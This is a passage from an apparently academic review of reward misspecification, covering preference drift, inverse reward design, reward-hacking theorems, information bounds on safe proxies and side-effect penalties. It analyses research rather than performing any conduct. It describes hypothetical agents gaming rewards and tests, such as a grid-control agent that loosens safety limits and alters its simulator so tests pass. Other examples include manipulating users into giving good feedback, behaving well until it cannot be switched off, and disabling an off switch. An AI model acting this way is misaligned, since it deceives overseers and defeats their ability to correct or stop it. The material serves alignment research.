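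If this is right, a fixed reward targets preferences that do not exist in advance, and doing nothing is a less neutral baseline than it looks. Without the recommender system, Bob would still have friends, newspapers and other apps, which would shape him too. Kanwal and Tran therefore treat alignment as a control problem, in which the designer regulates how a system affects the course of a person's preferences. They want that course to be coherent, grounded in good information, protected from manipulation, empowering, and endorsed by the person on reflection.

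These criteria describe good influence better than a satisfaction score does, but to train on them, a designer would need to measure them and weigh them against each other. Endorsement on reflection also brings back the original difficulty, because Bob the believer may reflect at length and still endorse what happened to him.

### Learning from old preferences

When people's preferences change on their own, the difficulty is more practical. Developers collect preference data over months or years, and standard training methods weight old judgments the same as new ones.

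*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The modified version multiplies the training loss for each pair by γ raised to the pair's age, so older pairs get less weight. This is different from the γ in the return, which discounts future rewards.

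Suppose the data covers 100 equal time steps and people's preferences changed 20 steps ago. Ordinary DPO gives the new preferences 20% of the weight. With γ = 0.95, which Son and colleagues used in several experiments, the new preferences get about 65%.

Son and colleagues tested this on a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, one reward model labelled the pairs before a certain date and another labelled the later pairs. When the two disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, the weighted method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than the standard methods at predicting current preferences. In another experiment, survey answers shifted gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Accuracy was above 60% with the weighting and around 55% without it. Adding the date to the prompt so that the model could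 infer the trend made little difference. When preferences did not change, the weighting did not noticeably worsen results.

Discounting data by age treats all old data as equally doubtful. But someone who now wants longer answers probably still wants true ones, so the old data about truthfulness remains useful. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a program designed to forget only what is out of date. The program chooses which of several language models' responses to show a user, and learns only from the user's rating of that response. It tracks its uncertainty along each direction in a space of learned features, and explores more where the uncertainty is higher.

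Suppose it has learned a user's tastes in both length and formality, and the taste in length then reverses. The program works as follows:

1. It predicts the rating of each response, picks one and observes the actual rating.
2. It becomes more confident along the feature direction of that response, as standard methods do.
3. If the prediction error was larger than this user's running average, it removes confidence along the same direction, in proportion to the square of the error. Confidence never falls below its starting level.

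A long response that gets a surprisingly bad rating thus reopens the question of length, while formality is largely unaffected.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also prove that when users' preferences change, a model that has stopped learning keeps incurring losses. If half of all users reverse their preferences, and the old favourite is worse than the new one by 0.4 on average, the expected loss is at least 0.2 per interaction for as long as the model runs.

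They tested the program on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. To simulate drift, they inverted all the ratings of some users, so that each user's best response became the worst. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Users with inverted ratings | Model that stopped learning | Model that keeps learning, no exploration | PEARL | Random choice |
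|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 0.537 |

When 50% of ratings are inverted, most of the gain comes from continuing to learn. Restoring uncertainty in selected directions adds 0.025. With no inverted ratings, PEARL scored 0.681 and the learner without exploration scored 0.684.

Inverting all of a user's ratings is an odd test of selective forgetting because it reverses the user's taste for accuracy along with the taste for length. The drift is partial only in that other users stay the same. The result shows that the program handles sudden reversals well, but it is weaker evidence for the case that motivated the design. Son and colleagues also simulated all their drift, and real preferences may change in ways that are harder to handle. A single surprising rating may be noise, since people's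 judgments vary even when their preferences have not changed.

Neither method accounts for why a preference changed. Son and colleagues describe theirs as closest to the privileged and initial objectives, because it treats present preferences as the right ones and then deploys a fixed model. If an earlier version of the system had changed what its users wanted, discounting the old data would give less weight to what they wanted before.

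### A written reward as evidence

A reward function can fail when the environment changes, even if nobody's preferences do. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects only dirt paths and grass, so her reward favours dirt over grass and does not mention lava. If the robot then encounters lava and follows her reward literally, it incurs no penalty for lava and takes the shortest route, which goes straight through it.

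Their proposal is that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and only in the setting she had in mind when she wrote it. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour that is good, by the true reward, in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

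The number β represents how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose the training map has one route over dirt and one over grass, and Alice can write a reward that leads the robot along one or the other. She writes the dirt reward. The dirt route is truly worth 3 and the grass route 1 under one hypothesis, and the values are swapped under the other. With β = 1, Alice would write the dirt reward with probability e³/(e³ + e¹) = 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second. If the robot considered the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand, it is now 88% sure that Alice prefers dirt.

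Lava also has a value, which could be −10, 0 or +10. Neither route crosses lava, so this value changes none of the numbers above. The robot learns nothing about lava from Alice's reward, even though lava is implicitly worth 0 under that reward.

The robot also has to take its uncertainty into account when it plans. If the three values are equally likely, lava is worth 0 on average, and a robot that maximises the average still drives through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning, in which the robot judges its options by the worst reward function among a sample of plausible ones. Lava then counts as −10, so the robot goes around it.

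In small grid worlds, the method greatly reduced how often the robot entered lava. It also helped against a form of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about every kind of ground during training, but on the new map one sensor read some cells as target and the other read them as grass. The robot could not tell which sensor Alice's reward ought to rely on, so it went to a target that both recognised. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements per cell. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward used those measurements directly. The method did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target and Alice's reward used the labels. The robot then had to explain behaviour based on the labels using weighted sums of the raw measurements, which made it harder to infer what Alice might want.

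Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually have to ask the designer instead. The method also requires the true reward to be among the robot's hypotheses. If the robot describes the ground only by its colour values and considers only weighted sums of them, it may have no hypothesis close to what Alice wants. The follow-up *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lets the possible true rewards differ from the rewards a designer can write, but the robot must still be able to reason over the possible true rewards.

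The central assumption, that the reward works well in training, also limits what the method can repair. If a designer mistakenly gives the pit a reward of +20, the agent jumps into the pit in training, and inverse reward design would treat this as evidence that the designer wants it to.

Even a designer who tests carefully may need many rounds of adjustment to find one reward that works in every training environment. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. Their method treats each one as an observation of a single true reward and infers a common reward from all of them. Each step is easier for the designer, but the reward for a feature that appears in none of the environments remains uncertain, as it did for the lava.

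### Rewards that users keep correcting

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes letting the reward function change with its users and surroundings. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own experience. Human raters who judge an action before seeing its consequences would limit such agents, because raters may not recognise a better strategy. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from measured consequences such as exam results, heart rate or carbon dioxide levels.

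Silver and Sutton sketch a two-level scheme for steering an agent towards what a particular user wants. At the lower level, the agent learns to maximise a scalar reward, which a neural network computes from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. For a user who asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. At the upper level, the user's feedback adjusts the network, so that it combines these signals differently if the user is unhappy with the results. An agent told to make paperclips would then receive a different reward once people showed concern, well before it had used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

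Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that a capable agent could exploit every part of this. It could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. Byrnes argues that the upper level does not help if it only chooses among reward functions that are all dangerous when a powerful agent maximises them.

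Byrnes accepts that trial and error works well today, as it did when the Gran Turismo team added a reward for overtaking. But Byrnes thinks the method fails once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by behaving well until nobody can switch it off.

The conspiracy example suggests that part of the problem could appear much earlier. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton allow that user feedback may be seen as the agent's single overall reward. If users give that feedback based on their preferences at the time, maximizing it is the real-time objective. Bob shows distress at the first conspiracy but delight at every later one, so after one step his feedback no longer corrects the system. The agent only needs to be able to change Bob's mind, which recommender systems may already do.

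If feedback instead only adjusts the network and gives the agent no direct reward, the agent has a weaker incentive to please or manipulate the user. The agent may still gain by preventing an adjustment that would lower its future reward. Silver and Sutton do not give enough detail to determine which version they intend.

Byrnes supports the claim that all the available rewards are dangerous with examples, not a proof, and thinks that a safe reward function probably exists, though nobody knows how to write it. Silver and Sutton give no argument that their network could represent such a function or that users' corrections would arrive in time. One possible compromise is to reward the agent only for results within a short period, such as the next hour. Byrnes grants that this might reduce the incentive to take control of the user, but it would also give up the planning over months and years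 that Silver and Sutton want.

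## Theory: how much information a safe reward needs

Even if a safe reward function exists, as Byrnes thinks, a designer who cannot write it must use a proxy that leaves something out. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) consider such omissions unavoidable and compare a reward function to a contract, which would ideally cover every contingency but in practice does not. Several theorems bear on how much a proxy can leave out before optimising it causes harm.

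### When a proxy can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

J_true(π) > J_true(π′)  and  J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

Here J is a policy's expected return. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return.

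In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but is unhackable, because it never ranks fewer clean rooms above more.

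That no longer holds if the robot can also clean a room with some probability. If it cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else, its average reward under the second proxy is 0.6. If it cleans the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen always, its average reward is 0.5. The owner values these policies at 0.6 and 1.5, so switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but leaves the owner worse off, which makes the proxy hackable.

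Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all policies are considered, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is trivial. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value. Multiplying the true reward by a positive constant or adding potential-based shaping preserves the ranking. A proxy that simplifies the true reward by ignoring some, but not all, of the differences between policies is therefore hackable.

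The proof is shortest for an agent that can pick a policy at random at the start and stick with it. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. The agent can mix these two, playing the best one with some probability and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy has the same value as some mixture under the true reward, and the same value as some mixture under the proxy. Suppose the matching mixture plays the best policy 30% of the time under the true reward and 70% of the time under the proxy. The 50% mixture is then better than the policy under the true reward and worse under the proxy, so the pair is hackable. The two percentages must therefore match for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

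Considering only policies that come close to the highest proxy return doesn't help, because the same theorem applies to them. Finite sets of policies allow exceptions, as with the robot that never acts at random.

The definition counts every disagreement, however small or unlikely, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict. A reward for washing dishes is hackable partly because it gives no credit for solving climate change, which a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to do by accident. The theorem rules out a blanket guarantee of safety, but it does not show how much harm an imperfect proxy will do.

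### Attributes left out of the reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the harm that results when a robot's proxy omits some of the things a person cares about. The model represents these things as attributes of the world. The person wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true utility is their sum. To represent users' limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 for each of these and 7 for each of the others, and then shifts resources steadily towards what the proxy rewards:

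| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. True utility rises at first, because revenue and engagement start out scarce, and then falls to below where it began.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it and spend the freed resources on something the proxy rewards. The result isn't necessarily disastrous, as in the table, where the omitted attributes stop at zero and the net loss is less than 2.

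Two conditions must hold for the loss to be unlimited. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when every attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far. Then, for any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually ends up below it if the omitted attribute can fall far enough, whichever attributes the designer omits and whatever algorithm the robot uses.

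One remedy is to make the robot hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that a gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. But the robot would then have to protect things nobody has told it about. The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. In the table, the designer should reward revenue and engagement at first, then stop rewarding them once all four attributes reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates can guarantee improvement if the designer always rewards whatever currently matters most per unit of resource. The robot must also avoid wasting resources and change the world slowly enough for the designer to react. The designer must remain able to change the proxy, which Byrnes doubts will be possible with a very capable agent.

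A proxy can also fail because it gives slightly too much reward for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the real one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an instrumental goal or move on to the real one. Reaching the real goal earns a large reward M but commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives M/20 for each step at the instrumental goal, the agent earns more on average by staying there forever than by moving on.

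### The proxy as a message

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how many bits of information a designer must supply to avoid a catastrophe. The true reward r\* assigns a number to each outcome, which can be a whole history of events. The designer sends a message about r\*, such as code, a set of human comparisons or a list of written principles, and the message determines the proxy r̂. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer must send the message before knowing which outcomes the environment will allow.

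The mutual information I(r\*; r̂) measures, in bits, how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. A message of fixed length must contain at least that many bits. If the message consists of people's choices between pairs of outcomes, and the selection of pairs reveals nothing about their preferences, each choice supplies at most one bit. Conveying a million bits then takes at least a million comparisons.

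To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues use two baselines:

- *Contemporary value* is the best expected true reward of a policy that uses no information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot with a random neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- *Primordial value* is the best expected true reward from fully optimising a reward function that contains no such information. A very capable robot with a random goal might rearrange the whole world into something of no use to people.

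Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two. One example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

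Eight months later, in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the same researchers called the lower baseline problematic because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually achieve. They replaced it with the value of a very simple sequence of states unrelated to people's preferences. In the video game Minecraft, for example, a random arrangement of blocks almost never contains the city a designer wants, or one the designer would hate. The upper baseline is now the value without any agent. An outcome halfway between the two baselines is catastrophic to degree 0.5. The new lower baseline does not change the result that follows, which assumes that someone who knows nothing about people's preferences would expect the same reward from every outcome.

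### The lower bound

The main theorem of the earlier paper is that if the agent's performance reaches the threshold V, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D(V ‖ b) / p

Here b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. The attainability p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about one specific outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. (If outcomes differ, p is the figure for the easiest one.) D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

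D(V ‖ b) = V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, D is 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. The requirement then depends on p:

| Attainability p | Minimum information | As a file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits | – |
| 0.01 | 233 bits | 29 bytes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |

A toy problem shows why p has this effect. Suppose each outcome is safe with probability 0.01 and attainable with probability one in a million, all independently. The reward is 1 for a safe outcome and 0 for an unsafe one.

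1. Give every outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000,000, then draw one label. The outcomes with that label are the attainable ones.
2. The designer writes the proxy before the draw. Afterwards, the agent picks the outcome with the highest proxy reward among those with the drawn label. The proxy therefore has to nominate one outcome for every label.
3. Without any information, a nominated outcome is safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits about the outcomes with that label.
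4. Rewards are independent, so information about one label is no help with another. The proxy needs 2.33 bits a million times over.

Because D is convex, the designer cannot reduce the total by concentrating on some labels and neglecting others. In effect, the designer has to plan for a million situations, only one of which will arise.

If the designer could wait until after the draw, only one label would matter. The designer could go down the list of attainable outcomes and name the first safe one, which would take about 8 bits on average and always keep the agent safe. This strongly supports updating the reward as the agent learns, a remedy Marklund and colleagues suggest. This remedy works only if the designer can recognise a safe outcome and find out what the agent can attain.

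### What the bound depends on

The bound is far more sensitive to how hard outcomes are to attain than to how rare safe outcomes are. Making each outcome a hundred times harder to attain raises the requirement a hundredfold, while lowering the baseline from 0.01 to 0.0001, also a hundredfold change, raises D only from 2.33 to 5.64 bits.

For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The first figure seems too high for D, which counts only the bits needed to single out a safe outcome, not the bits in a full description. D would reach a terabyte only if fewer than one outcome in 2 to the power of several trillion were safe. That is conceivable if the outcomes include every possible string of log data, since most such strings are gibberish. But then a short rule,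 such as "the logs must be readable", would exclude nearly all the bad outcomes. The theorem doesn't allow for such rules because it assumes that the reward of each outcome is independent of all the others.

A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters that the agent already knows. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same reward, and rewards are independent across clusters. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance of attaining at least one outcome in the cluster. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may hardly help, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. In the extreme case where a cluster's outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, p does not change and the figure is still 2.3 million bits.

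At the opposite extreme, suppose a cluster contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million. The chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the bound drops to 3.7 bits. Many things people want are broad clusters like this. Countless histories fit the description "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt", and a capable grid operator could nearly always bring one about. For such goals, the theorem gives no reason to think the message must be enormous. It also doesn't prove that a short message is enough, because it gives only a minimum.

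The theorems also assume that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good. This assumption is doubtful in the real world. Marklund and colleagues point out in their later paper that people have long been improving their surroundings, so the present state of the world carries information about what they want. An agent could learn from this information without any message from the designer.

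The argument relies on the reward depending only on outcomes, not on its being a single number. If the proxy gave each outcome ten scores, an agent that chose between policies by their outcomes would need just as much information about what people want. The robot that falls over is harmless without any message, and the theorem does not cover rewards for the actions themselves, such as a reward for imitating a person.

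### Limited optimisation

The bound applies to an agent that maximises its proxy without restraint. Marklund and colleagues also study an agent that starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and is penalised for moving away from it. This multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λ × its expected proxy reward), where λ represents optimisation pressure, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With two starting policies whose expected proxy rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, λ = 1 raises the probability of the first from 50% to 55%, and λ = 100 raises it to almost 100%.

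They prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. However small the amount of information, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount, and a λ above zero, that together give better performance than the contemporary value. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

The proof uses a proxy that is a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. Under light optimisation pressure, the noise raises the scores of good and bad policies equally often, so its effects cancel on average. The true-reward component always gives better policies higher scores, so performance improves. Under heavy pressure, the agent increasingly picks whichever policy gets the largest boost from the noise.

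The theorem does not establish how large the gain is or how much pressure is safe, though experiments have measured thresholds at which stronger agents start to do worse. Developers of language models already limit the pressure by penalising distance from the pretrained model or stopping training early, but both methods also limit how much good a capable agent can do.

### Models trained on human text

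Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. This is hard to accept for reward models built from language models, because of the independence assumption. The text used to train language models describes blackouts in thousands of ways, and a reward model built from one can recognise a blackout in a report unlike any it was trained on. The text gives it something like the clusters of the second theorem, but much larger than those a designer could list.

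Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how little a designer has to add, for some tasks, to a language model already pretrained on terabytes of data. They looked for the shortest program that reaches a given score when it can use the model's weights. The length includes any examples or extra weights in the program, but not standard software libraries. For a model with 32 billion parameters, a 4,358-bit program was enough to reach 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Without an added program, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a 3,992-bit program raised a standard score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4.

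If human values are similar, the designer's own message can be short, because it only has to point to something the model has already learned. This would not contradict the bound, because human text contains information about what people want and so counts as part of the message. One terabyte of text is 8 trillion bits, more than the 2.3 trillion the bound requires at an attainability of 10⁻¹², although only some of that information concerns people's preferences.

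However, Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, not judgments about which outcomes are safe. Their scores are averages over ordinary inputs. A very capable agent would search for the outcomes that the reward model scores highest, and a reward model that is right about 99% of ordinary outcomes could be wrong about those. The reward model's clusters may also stop matching people's preferences for outcomes unlike anything in the text. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work, and their attainability figures are guesses rather than measurements. We therefore cannot tell from the bound whether a reward model trained on human text would be safe to maximise.

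## Experiments with penalties for side effects

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies for an incomplete proxy is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, even though the robot hasn't been told what they are. Since 2016, researchers have tried to do this by penalising change in general.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward and a detour takes time. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption. The paper suggests a general penalty for side effects instead. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves,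 so an unplanned change is more likely to be bad than good. Knocking over furniture is also bad in almost any task, so a penalty that works for one robot might work for others. Unlike potential-based shaping, such a penalty is meant to change the optimal policy.

### Two measures of impact

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

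total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart s and s′ are, and β is the weight on the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but will not break a vase to save a few steps.

The simplest choice of d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. This measure fails in a puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right. The agent can push it back, but then ends up on the other side of it, so neither route lets the agent return to the exact baseline state. Both routes get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one.

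*Relative reachability* instead measures how much the agent has lost:

d(s; s′) = the average over all states x of max(0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x))

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 otherwise. Suppose the world has 100 states, all reachable before the push. If pushing the box right puts 10 of them out of reach and pushing it down puts 60 out of reach, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.6. With β = 10 and the penalty applied only once, the difference is 5 points, which is enough to justify a detour that reduces the reward by 2 points.

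Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the best return it could get under that reward after taking action a in state s. It then compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

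R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose two auxiliary rewards are worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing. Pushing the box into the corner changes them to 4 and 6, and pushing it right changes them to 9 and 7. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty is 6/16 = 0.375 for pushing the box into the corner and 2/16 = 0.125 for pushing it right.

The idea is that breaking things interferes with many goals at once, probably including the one the designer failed to write down. If the agent stays able to pursue random goals, it can still do what the designer wanted after the designer corrects the reward. In the box puzzle, five random rewards were enough.

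AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that hides to avoid being switched off keeps its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also stop an agent from making improvements that people would welcome.

### The choice of baseline

Both measures need a baseline, and a poor choice can create new problems.

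The starting state is the obvious baseline for measuring side effects. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the change can't be undone, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to keep the world as it was.

The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty at every later step that the vase stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

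The *stepwise inaction* baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But comparing only one step ahead misses delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent is switched on, and it will be shut down unless it disables an off switch within two steps. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore only 1. To fix this, both teams simulate what happens if the agent does nothing from then on. The agent then stays on if it has disabled the switch and is shut down if it hasn't, so the penalty is large.

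Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents in each world for 10,000 episodes, with 20 runs per setting. These are the results for relative reachability with a discount for distant states:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish | Safe | Safe |
| Inaction | Safe | Puts the vase back | Safe |
| Stepwise inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| No penalty | Mostly safe | Safe | Jams the box in the corner |

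Agents without a penalty did well in the sushi and vase worlds, so the penalty itself caused the harm. For each setting, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that did best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted, which gave the penalties an advantage that a real designer would not have.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five similar worlds. With a perfect model of the world and the stepwise baseline, it avoided the side effect in all of them. A version that learned without a model disabled the off switch, for the reason shown in the calculation above. They also found that the agent never finished the task if λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which every auxiliary reward is worth nothing. The penalty fraction is then 1, so the agent earns 1 − λ for reaching the goal, which is negative when λ is above 1.

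### A larger test

These worlds have a few dozen states, and relative reachability compares every pair of them. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, but the reward ignores fragile green patterns, which play the role of the vase. The paper concluded that both measures needed more research before they could handle worlds of this kind.

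Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to this game with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to predict the returns from this reward, then trained on the task with the penalty. Compared with the same learning algorithm (PPO) without a penalty, the results were:

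| Task | Damage to green patterns | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% of PPO's | Slightly higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

The experiments also included a cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state. On the two tasks where AUP reduced damage least, the agent with the cruder penalty protected the green patterns better but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it usually wandered around and earned nothing. This again shows the weakness of the starting-state baseline, which penalizes the agent even for changes it didn't cause.

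The results show that avoiding side effects need not reduce the task reward, at least for agents that have not fully learned the task. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also worked as a kind of shaping. But the main comparison tested agents in the same eight worlds they had trained in. The agent's behavior also still depended heavily on the penalty's weight, λ. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving.

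### Objections and replies

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, collect the main objections to these methods.

Doing nothing is not always safe. An agent that does nothing while driving on a motorway will crash. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent using the stepwise baseline may therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A designer can instead use a policy known to be safe as the baseline, such as following the road, but has to write one for each kind of task.

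Some offsetting is also desirable. If an agent opens the front door to go shopping, the wind may knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door, and doesn't reduce the penalty if it closes the door. According to Lindner and colleagues, Krakovna and others replied in 2020 that designers could return to the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent while the task remains complete, so that it has no reason to undo its work. Lindner and colleagues objected that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that an agent that keeps receiving rewards after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off. They considered the problem unsolved. The stepwise baseline remains in use, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which penalises only changes for the worse.

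A different problem arises with very capable agents, which can predict that in a chaotic world any movement eventually changes the weather. Such an agent will find that every action has an enormous impact, so it will do nothing unless λ is so small that the penalty no longer prevents real damage. One proposed solution is to compare the probabilities of outcomes rather than two exact futures, so that random disturbances average out, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version.

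The most serious objection is that the penalty measures the size of a change, not whether the change is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of oxygen. No value of λ fixes this. The designer could choose auxiliary rewards that reflect which changes matter, but would then have to specify what people value, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Random auxiliary rewards work when damage also reduces the agent's options, as with a jammed box. They offer much less protection for things that people value but have little effect on what the agent can do.

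### Fixed weights and limits

A designer also has to choose λ, the weight of the penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be so narrow that the designer skips past it, and the agent goes from doing nothing to doing damage.

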